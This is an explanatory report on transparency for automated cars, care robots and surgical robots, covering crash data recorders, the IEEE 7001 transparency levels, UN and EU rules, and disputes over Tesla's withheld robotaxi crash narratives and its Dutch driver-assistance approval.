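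Until there are specific requirements, the most useful precaution would be to save the network's raw output and enough data to run the network again. SAE's industry guidance, *Best Practice for Data Collection for Automated Driving System Dedicated Vehicles*, recommends 39 items of data to show what the system "saw" and "did", and to identify technical factors that contributed to the event. With an end-to-end model, good evidence of what the system "saw" and "did" may still not be enough to identify those factors.

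### Cost and the choice of trigger

Carmakers and their suppliers object to the amount of data required. In *Shaping the standard*, CLEPA, the European suppliers' association, welcomes the UN rules but argues that the DSSAD requirements must be proportionate. It warns that keeping non-essential data would raise cloud storage costs, complicate vehicle designs and make compliance harder.

The objection is stronger for continuous recording than for short clips. Suppose a car has eight cameras, each saving ten half-megabyte images a second. Keeping everything would take 144 gigabytes an hour. Keeping only the 14 seconds around a collision would take 0.56 gigabytes, which is little for a modern car, and collisions are rare.

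OICA and CLEPA's *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026), a paper by two industry associations, argues that sudden deceleration is too sensitive a trigger for recording data on trucks and buses if the vehicles have to keep the recordings for several months. A bus that brakes hard many times a day would fill its storage with recordings of uneventful stops or overwrite the recording of a real accident.

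Regulators' main reply is that investigators need detail to reconstruct an accident. A parallel dispute over event data recorders is the clearest example. Industry representatives opposed taking ten samples a second instead of two because of the work involved, but regulators supported the higher rate and the group adopted it in March 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs. At 12 metres per second, a car travels 6 metres between samples at the lower rate and 1.2 metres at the higher one. In the invented collision, two samples a second could have missed the 0.2-second brake delay. GlobalAutoRegs reports that notes from a June meeting still list disagreements over sampling rates.

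Recording near misses is harder to justify on cost but could prevent more accidents. If the woman had jumped back at the last moment, the car's late decision would have been just as bad, but no collision would have triggered a recording. The European Commission proposed a trigger based on time to collision, which is distance divided by closing speed (GlobalAutoRegs, *WP.29 Regulatory Project*, 2025). This time was 0.8 seconds when the robotaxi gave the brake command. A one-second threshold would have caught the near miss, but it might also save many recordings of cars passing close to people who were never in danger. The working group has postponed near misses to a second phase and says it first needs to clarify the concept and what recording them would contribute to safety.

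### Privacy and control of access

Mandatory images make privacy a bigger problem than with event data recorders. Fourteen seconds of video can show bystanders' faces, other cars' number plates and the front door of a passenger's home. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation warned NHTSA that the UN rules could put personal privacy and confidential business information at risk. Recording only around a trigger, encrypting the data and deleting it on a fixed date all limit the exposure. But blurring every face in the stored copy could destroy evidence, such as whether a pedestrian had looked towards the car.

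A recorder is of little use to investigators if the company involved decides what data they get. After a Tesla on Autopilot killed a woman in Florida in 2019, the company said it did not have key data from the crash. The Washington Post reported in 2025 that an expert for the victims' side recovered the data from a chip in the car, and that Tesla later said in court that the data had been on its servers all along. A standard interface would have made the copy in the car easier to read, but it would not have helped if the only copy had been on the company's servers.

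A public standard for the interface therefore solves only part of the problem. The rules also have to specify who may demand the data, how quickly the company must hand it over and how to check that it is complete. A digital signature made in the car at the time of the crash would reveal later changes. Consumer Reports wants state and local authorities to keep their power to collect such data, and argues that federal rules should set a minimum for transparency, not a maximum.

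The UN group already lists the DSSAD among the parts of the new rules that need amendment or improvement.

### Recorders for mobile and surgical robots

Care robots have no equivalent of the DSSAD. In 2022, Winfield, Jirotka and two colleagues published a draft open standard for an ethical black box in social robots. The standard covers sensor data, actuator data and the robot's control decisions, but it is voluntary. Many robots run on ROS, software that can record the messages passing between a robot's components. Developers use these recordings to find bugs, and often switch recording off or delete the files once the robot is in use.

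The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, requires manufacturers of machines with "self-evolving" behaviour to make it possible to record data on safety-related decisions and keep it for a year. The data is meant to let authorities check that the machine complies with the law, so a resident injured by a robot cannot count on getting it through the regulation.

A home robot also records more intimate information than a car. A camera that saves the seconds around every fall could capture someone undressed in the bathroom. A log of positions, joint movements and contact forces would be less intrusive. It could still show whether the robot had pushed the person, but probably not why the robot had failed to recognise that she was on the floor.

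Surgical robots can already produce detailed records. Researchers have used a recorder made by Intuitive, which makes the da Vinci robot, to save video and the instruments' exact movements. Some hospitals have installed "operating room black boxes", which record video, sound and the patient's vital signs. Hospitals and researchers mostly use these systems to study surgical skill and teamwork. With today's robots, such recordings contain most of what an investigator needs, because a surgeon controls the movements and can explain them afterwards.

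A robot with a learned policy would need a log of its decisions as well. SRT-H, the system that clipped and cut tubes on pig gallbladders, would be unusually easy to log because its planner's written instructions would take up almost no storage. If the robot cut the wrong tube, an investigator could compare the instruction with the video. If the instruction was to cut the left tube and the robot cut the right one, the motion policy would be the likely cause. If the instruction itself named the wrong tube, the fault would lie with the planner, and the investigator would still have to find out what in the images had led to the error.

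## How much transparency is required, and who receives it

An investigator can use a surgical robot's log only if the manufacturer kept one and has to hand it over. A voluntary standard from the engineering association IEEE grades how much a machine and its makers disclose to different groups of people. New UN rules on automated driving and EU laws on AI and machinery make some disclosure compulsory, mostly to regulators. Two recent disputes over Tesla's driving software concern how much of that information the public should also receive.

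### The IEEE scale

IEEE 7001 scores a system from 0 to 5 for each of five groups: users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers with their expert witnesses. A score of 0 means no transparency. The higher levels range from minimally acceptable to stringent, according to the IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*. Each level is a requirement, and an assessor checks whether the system demonstrably meets it.

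Winfield and colleagues give shortened versions of two sets of levels for robots, taken from the 2021 draft.

| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A manual explains how the robot will behave in different circumstances | A device records the robot's surroundings before and during an accident and can play the recording back |
| 2 | The manual takes the form of an interactive visualisation or simulation | A time-stamped log records sensor inputs, user commands and actuator outputs |
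| 3 | The robot can answer "why did you just do that?" in text or speech | The log follows an open or industry standard and includes high-level decisions |
| 4 | The robot can answer "what would you do if…?" | The log includes the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | The designers also give investigators tools for visualising the log |

The levels for investigators are cumulative, so a robot at level 3 also meets levels 1 and 2. The levels for users are not cumulative, so a robot that answers questions but comes without a manual meets level 3 and fails level 1. Its score for users is therefore a list of levels rather than a single number.

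The drafters wanted level 1 to describe what a well-designed machine already had or could easily be given, and the higher levels to challenge designers. In 2021 they considered levels 3 and 4 of the scale for users to be beyond the state of the art. Robots with language models can now answer the questions at both levels fluently, though not always correctly.

A system complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for a single group, so a robot with only a decent manual would comply. Winfield and colleagues therefore call a bare claim of compliance misleading and want makers to state the result for every group. Makers should choose the levels for each machine based on an ethical risk assessment, which lists the physical, psychological and social harms the machine could cause.

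### Scoring a hospital cleaning robot

Winfield and colleagues illustrate the method with an invented company, nextVac, which makes vacuum cleaners for homes and wants to sell a robot cleaner to hospitals and care homes. The company writes down how transparent the robot will need to be before designing it.

| Group | Levels required | What the robot and its maker must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 and 2 | A manual on use and maintenance, and an interactive visual guide |
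| Public | 1 and 2 | An obviously mechanical appearance, lights and sounds that indicate what it is doing, visible cues to where its sensors are, and public information about the data it stores |
| Certifiers | 3 | Safety certification, a description of the system and how the company validated it, and a simulation of the robot |
| Investigators | 3 | A standard-format log that includes high-level decisions but no personal data |
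| Lawyers | 4 | Certified quality management, an ethical risk assessment, processes for ethical governance, and complete audit trails |

The company also has to justify what it leaves out. It decides against a "why" function because the cleaner has few behaviours and can signal them with lights and sounds.

The robot does not exist yet, but an assessor could later check the finished machine against this specification. If the log records sensor readings, commands and decisions such as "return to charger", but in nextVac's own file format, the robot scores 2 for investigators, because level 3 requires a standard format. If the interactive guide is unfinished, the score for users drops to 1. The excellent score for lawyers doesn't make up for either shortfall, because the standard scores each group separately and does not average the results.

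A care robot that learns needs at least one higher level. nextVac argued that investigators could do without the reasons for the cleaner's decisions because it has few behaviours and does not learn, but neither is true of the care robot. If the care robot drives past a resident who has fallen, a level 3 log might record "continue to kitchen". An engineer could look up the rule that produced such a decision in the cleaner, but a learned policy has no such rule and may have changed since the accident. The care robot should therefore meet level 4 for investigators, so that the log also gives the reason, for example "continue to kitchen: resident is resting on a mat". The log should also identify the policy version that was running.

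### A reason can be present and wrong

A language model might have written "resident is resting on a mat" without the sentence affecting the robot's decision. An assessor can still award level 4 if every decision has a reason beside it. By that check, a car running ORION would score the same as one running Alpamayo-1.5, even though only Alpamayo-1.5's path followed the meaning of its text.

The standard's definition of transparency is stricter than this check because it requires information to be honest and relevant to the causes of the behaviour. The drafters probably intended the definition to apply at every level, so that an unfaithful reason would not count towards level 4. But an assessor would then need a way to tell faithful reasons from unfaithful ones, and checking that the feature is present does not provide one.

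A yes-or-no check made sense because the same standard has to cover toys, chatbots and driverless cars. Faithfulness is a matter of degree, and measuring it takes experiments and access to the model. Winfield and colleagues describe how hard it was to write definitions general enough for all these systems and precise enough for assessors to apply. They hoped others would write more specific versions of the standard for fields such as vehicles and healthcare.

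A version for learned robots could add a test to level 4. The assessor might take 200 logged decisions and rerun each one twice in simulation, once without the stated cause (here, the mat) and once without an irrelevant object. If removing the stated cause changes 150 decisions and removing the irrelevant object changes 10, the logged reasons are informative. If each changes about 10, the reasons are close to worthless, even if they sound sensible. To test what the robot tells users, the assessor could stage some of the situations it answers questions about.

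### What the UN rules ask carmakers to prove

GlobalAutoRegs summarises the Global Technical Regulation, part of the UN driving rules approved in June 2026, as requiring a safety management system; tests in simulation, on tracks and on real roads; a safety case covering the whole driving task; and monitoring and reporting once the cars are in use. The rules do not rely on a checklist of features.

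A safety case starts from a claim and breaks it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one. For a robotaxi, a claim might be that the car drives safely past schools when children are arriving. That could depend on four others:

- The car recognises the school zone and slows down, which engineers can check against maps and recorded drives.
- It detects a child who steps out between parked cars, which they can test on a track with a moving dummy.
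- It brakes in time at the speed it has chosen, which follows from brake tests and a calculation.
- If it asks a remote assistant about a school bus, a wrong answer does not make it drive past children.

A safety case requires a company to write down its assumptions. A safety case for Uber's Tempe car would have needed a claim that the operator would brake whenever the software did not, and evidence that operators were watching the road. Uber rarely checked its videos of the operators, so it would have had little evidence to offer.

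However, the manufacturer writes the safety case and chooses its claims, and it can't address a hazard that nobody there has thought of. A long, confidently worded document may persuade a reader without time to check the evidence. The other two requirements partly guard against these problems. The safety management system consists of the company's procedures for finding hazards, approving software changes and learning from incidents. Under Regulation 185, the version for countries that approve cars before sale, the authorities audit those procedures as well as the car. In-service reports show whether the claims hold on the road. A claim that new software makes cars stop for school buses is much weaker if cars are still reported passing them after the update, as happened with Waymo.

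Requirements may still differ between countries. According to GlobalAutoRegs, China's representative said in January that China's national regulation builds on the draft but adds more detailed provisions. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that Canada's representative stressed the work of monitoring how the rules are carried out.

### EU law for medical assistants and robots

The EU's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" AI systems, but most of these duties do not apply directly to cars or aircraft, which have their own safety laws. The Act only requires the EU to take its standards into account when writing future rules under those laws. A diagnostic tool falls under the high-risk duties if its software needs an outside assessment as a medical device.

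The tool must record events automatically throughout its life, so that its maker and the hospital can spot risks and monitor how it works. Both must keep the logs they control for at least six months.

The maker must also give the hospital instructions that cover the tool's purpose, its accuracy, the circumstances in which it may be unsafe and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of patients. This is close to what a doctor needs at the bedside. If the tool can produce information that helps explain its output, the instructions must describe that capability, but the Act does not require an explanation with every diagnosis.

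To allow human oversight, the maker must design the tool so that a supervisor can understand its limits, notice faults, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state. The supervisor must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. The trial with AI-trained physicians in Pakistan suggests that awareness alone does not prevent this bias.

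The Act entitles patients to less information than it does hospitals. It gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions, but only for listed uses, such as credit scoring and emergency triage. The list does not cover tools that count as high-risk only because they are medical devices.

These duties also do not apply yet. In May 2026, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, agreed to postpone them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A separate duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, has applied since 2 August 2026 and covers care robots that talk.

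The same agreement exempts machinery from meeting the Act's high-risk requirements directly and leaves the European Commission to add equivalent ones under the Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027. Besides the year-long record of safety-related decisions, the regulation requires that a machine with "self-evolving" behaviour stay within its defined task and space, and that people be able to correct it at any time. Where relevant, an autonomous mobile machine must let a supervisor receive information from it and stop it remotely.

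The regulation's most direct transparency requirement is that such a machine should, where relevant, communicate its planned actions to operators, including "what it is going to do and why". Operators are people who use, maintain, clean or move the machine, so a neighbour visiting the resident does not count as one, even though the robot may also move towards the neighbour.

### How far the laws go on the IEEE scale

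None of these laws uses the IEEE levels, so the comparison below is an interpretation, and a lawyer might place some of the requirements differently.

| Law and machine | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| UN driving rules, robotaxi | Level 1 | Level 2 and parts of level 3: images, time-stamped events and a standard interface |
| AI Act, diagnostic tool | Level 1 | Part of level 2: a log of events, but not necessarily every input and output |
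| Machinery Regulation, care robot that learns | Level 1 and something close to level 3 | Strictly level 0, but with some of the content of levels 3 and 4 |

The result is zero because the regulation does not require the robot to record its surroundings, which is level 1, and each level requires the ones below it. This is odd because a log of safety decisions without video may be the better choice in a home, where a camera could film people in the bedroom or bathroom. Recording the scene makes more sense as the first level for systems used on a street.

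None of the three laws clearly requires level 4, a log of reasons. The Machinery Regulation comes closest because it requires data on the "decision-making process", which authorities could interpret to include reasons. If they do, they should also ask how the manufacturer knows that the reasons are faithful.

The laws require much more disclosure to certifiers. A safety case with its supporting tests goes well beyond a basic description of the system, and the AI Act lets authorities inspect training data and, under stricter conditions, source code. The public gets very little of this, and the public levels that Winfield and colleagues describe would not change that. Those levels concern whether people can recognise a machine and learn what data it collects, so a company could meet them in full without publishing anything about its crashes.

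### The crash narratives Tesla withheld

In the United States, an NHTSA order has required companies to report crashes of automated cars, and of cars with some driver-assistance systems, since 2021. NHTSA renewed the order in amended form in April 2025, as Mondaq describes. Each report contains structured fields, such as the date and speed, and a written narrative. NHTSA publishes the reports, but a company can ask it to withhold the narrative, the software version and whether the car was within the conditions it was designed for.

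Tesla asked for the narrative of every robotaxi crash to be kept confidential. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* reports that no other operator of automated cars did so, and that Waymo, Zoox and others supplied detailed accounts. Tesla said publication would cause it financial harm because competitors could use the narratives to judge its progress. Engadget's *Tesla is trying to stop certain self-driving crash data becoming public* reports that Tesla argued in a lawsuit The Washington Post brought for similar records that rivals could work out how well each version of its software performed. Tesla also asked NHTSA for confidentiality in a separate defect investigation, adding that its documents could reveal how it examines incidents and learns from its cars.

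The judge in the Post's case largely agreed. Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026) reports that the court found the narratives and version data confidential because releasing them would harm Tesla's competitive position, but was not persuaded that releasing the data on operating conditions would. Outsiders find such claims hard to overturn. The Department of Justice's *Greenspan v. DOT* (2025) summarises another case, about Tesla records that NHTSA had promised to keep secret, in which the judge put the burden on the requester to point to specific public information that duplicated the records.

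In May 2026, soon after the Post ruling, Tesla released all 17 robotaxi narratives anyway. They cover crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026, counted below by what happened.

| What happened, according to Tesla | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Another road user ran into the Tesla | 8 |
| The software drove into a stationary object, such as a chain, a pole or a parked truck | 5 |
| A remote operator drove into a fence or a barricade | 2 |
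| A dog ran into the car | 1 |
| The car hit a kerb after a puncture | 1 |

Publication mostly helped Tesla. In six of the eight crashes in the first row, its car was standing still. People who had seen only a list of 17 crashes could not have known that, and some had assumed the worst.

Two crashes happened while remote operators were driving. In July 2025, a Tesla robotaxi would not move forward, and the safety monitor in the car asked for help. A remote operator took over, accelerated and drove up a kerb into a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026, another remote operator drove a robotaxi into a construction barricade at 9 mph. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* notes that remote workers at other companies typically advise the software rather than drive the cars.

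All 17 reports listed the automated driving system as engaged, so for these two the public record identified the wrong driver until the narratives came out. This is a strong argument for publishing narratives as well as fields, since the narratives, which had been confidential, contained the cause.

The crash reporting has since improved in one respect. According to Electrek (2026), Tesla's report on a third crash of this kind, in Houston, stated in a structured field that a remote operator had been driving. But Tesla does not disclose how often remote operators take over, so nobody outside the company can calculate a crash rate or tell whether the three crashes came from 300 takeovers, which would be alarming, or from 300,000.

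### The evidence behind the Dutch approval

On 10 April 2026, the Dutch vehicle authority RDW approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a driver-assistance system that steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver watches the road. Because the driver remains responsible, the UN rules for automated driving systems do not apply to it. RDW approved the system under an EU procedure for new technology that existing rules do not fully cover.

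RDW has not published its test criteria or results. Its general manager said, "Trust us on this, we tested it extensively" (ARY News, *Tesla faces EU skepticism over automated-driving tech, records show*). For *Pressured by Tesla, European Regulators Keep 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data Secret*, Kirkham and Mannes (2026) obtained emails showing that Tesla had pressed RDW since late 2024 to keep documents about the review confidential. RDW told them that releasing the details would violate Tesla's commercial secrets, but experts in European vehicle-safety law told them that RDW was withholding far too much on that ground.

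RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes some of that testing. The authority carried out more than 1,000 test runs over more than 3,000 hours, on tracks and public roads. It also used data from 1.8 million kilometres driven in Europe with the system, and compared the test cars with recent Teslas without it. Its own experts reviewed Tesla's statistics. RDW now requires monthly instead of yearly reports from Tesla. It says it is as open as the law on approvals allows, since manufacturers share sensitive information with it in confidence.

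This is far more than a formality, but an outsider can't judge the comparison without knowing who drove the test cars, on which roads, and what counted as a failure. If trained test drivers supervised the system and ordinary owners drove the other Teslas, the test cars could have done better because of their drivers rather than the software. RDW may well have allowed for this.

The same problem affects RDW's statement that nearly 40,000 Teslas with the system had covered 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". It does not define "relevant" or specify how much of that distance the cars drove with the system on. Even if there were no incidents, the true rate could be as high as one in 8 million kilometres (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). The distance is also much too short to assess deaths. The Netherlands has roughly one road death for every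 200 million kilometres driven, so 24 million kilometres of ordinary driving would cause about 0.1 deaths on average.

What Tesla told the regulators is also disputed. Reuters' *Exclusive-Tesla presented misleading 'Full Self-Driving' safety data to European regulators* (2026) reports that the company showed Dutch and Swedish officials its own safety statistics, which independent researchers have called misleading marketing. A letter to NHTSA on the website of Senator Markey's office makes a similar complaint and says the affair exposed gaps in the agency's data. RDW denied that Tesla had given it misleading data, according to NL Times' *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data* (2026), and told Kirkham and Mannes that it had not relied on Tesla's statistics. Both sides could be right if the American figures were poor and the European data behind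 the approval were sound, and publishing the European data would settle the question.

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group, has been asking for openness since April. ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* notes that the NTSB had just linked two fatal crashes in the US to drivers' overreliance on assistance systems, and questions how RDW assessed overreliance that develops over weeks or months of use. ETSC's *Letter to Minister on FSD Supervised* argues that no public evidence shows benefits beyond those of the crash-avoidance technology that EU law already requires. RDW's statement that the system is at least as safe as other driver-assistance systems does not answer this, because it does not compare the system with that required technology.

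SicurAUTO.it's *TAD Tesla (ex FSD)* (2026) reports that by December eleven other countries had recognised the Dutch approval of the system, now called Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe, but RDW had still not published its criteria or results. According to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026), member states may vote on EU-wide approval on 15 December, in a committee that meets behind closed doors. Approval needs at least 15 countries with 65% of the EU's population. If member states reject it, the Netherlands must withdraw its approval within six months.

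Public argument has already changed one feature of Tesla's system. The system let drivers set a speed up to 50% over the limit, and Sweden's transport administration objected. TechCentral.ie's *Tesla's Christmas wish* reports that Tesla then agreed with Germany to cap the excess at 10%. Any driver can see that setting on the screen. But people outside the approval process don't know the results of tests of how well the system detects inattentive drivers, so they can't object to a weak one.

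### What to publish and what to hold back

Tesla's worry about competitors is most convincing for version data. A rival that could link crashes to software versions might learn which changes worked. But outsiders need the same data to check whether a repair worked, as with Waymo's fix for how its cars behave around school buses. A regulator could replace the version numbers with arbitrary labels, which would let researchers compare crashes before and after an update without revealing the actual versions, though rivals could still guess some of them from the dates.

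The case for hiding crash narratives is weaker. Reporting that a car drove into a metal chain at 6 mph reveals little about how its software works, and Tesla's competitors had been publishing such accounts all along.

Regulators also have their own reason to keep some details secret. If RDW published every test scenario, manufacturers could tune their software to pass those scenarios and neglect others. That justifies withholding the exact scenarios until the authority retires them, but not the criteria, the definition of a failure or the overall results. Manufacturers might share less with an authority that publishes more, but it can require them to disclose information because they need its approval to sell their systems.

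Security is more often a reason to delay disclosure than to keep information secret permanently. Winfield and colleagues note that a lack of transparency is often the first line of defence against attackers. A precise description of the markings that make a robotaxi ignore a stop sign would help a vandal, so the company should fix the fault before anyone publishes the description. Afterwards, other manufacturers may need the details to check their own cars.

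Privacy depends more on who appears in the data than on the company's interests. Crash statistics rarely identify anyone, but a video of the crash or a care robot's log may reveal a person's face, home or illness. Such records should go to investigators and, where possible, to the person concerned. Winfield and colleagues also suggest disclosing how the data is protected. In their example of a medical assistant, an assessor checks that the software encrypts patient records and that only a fixed list of care providers can read them. A hospital can publish the result of that check without releasing any patient records.
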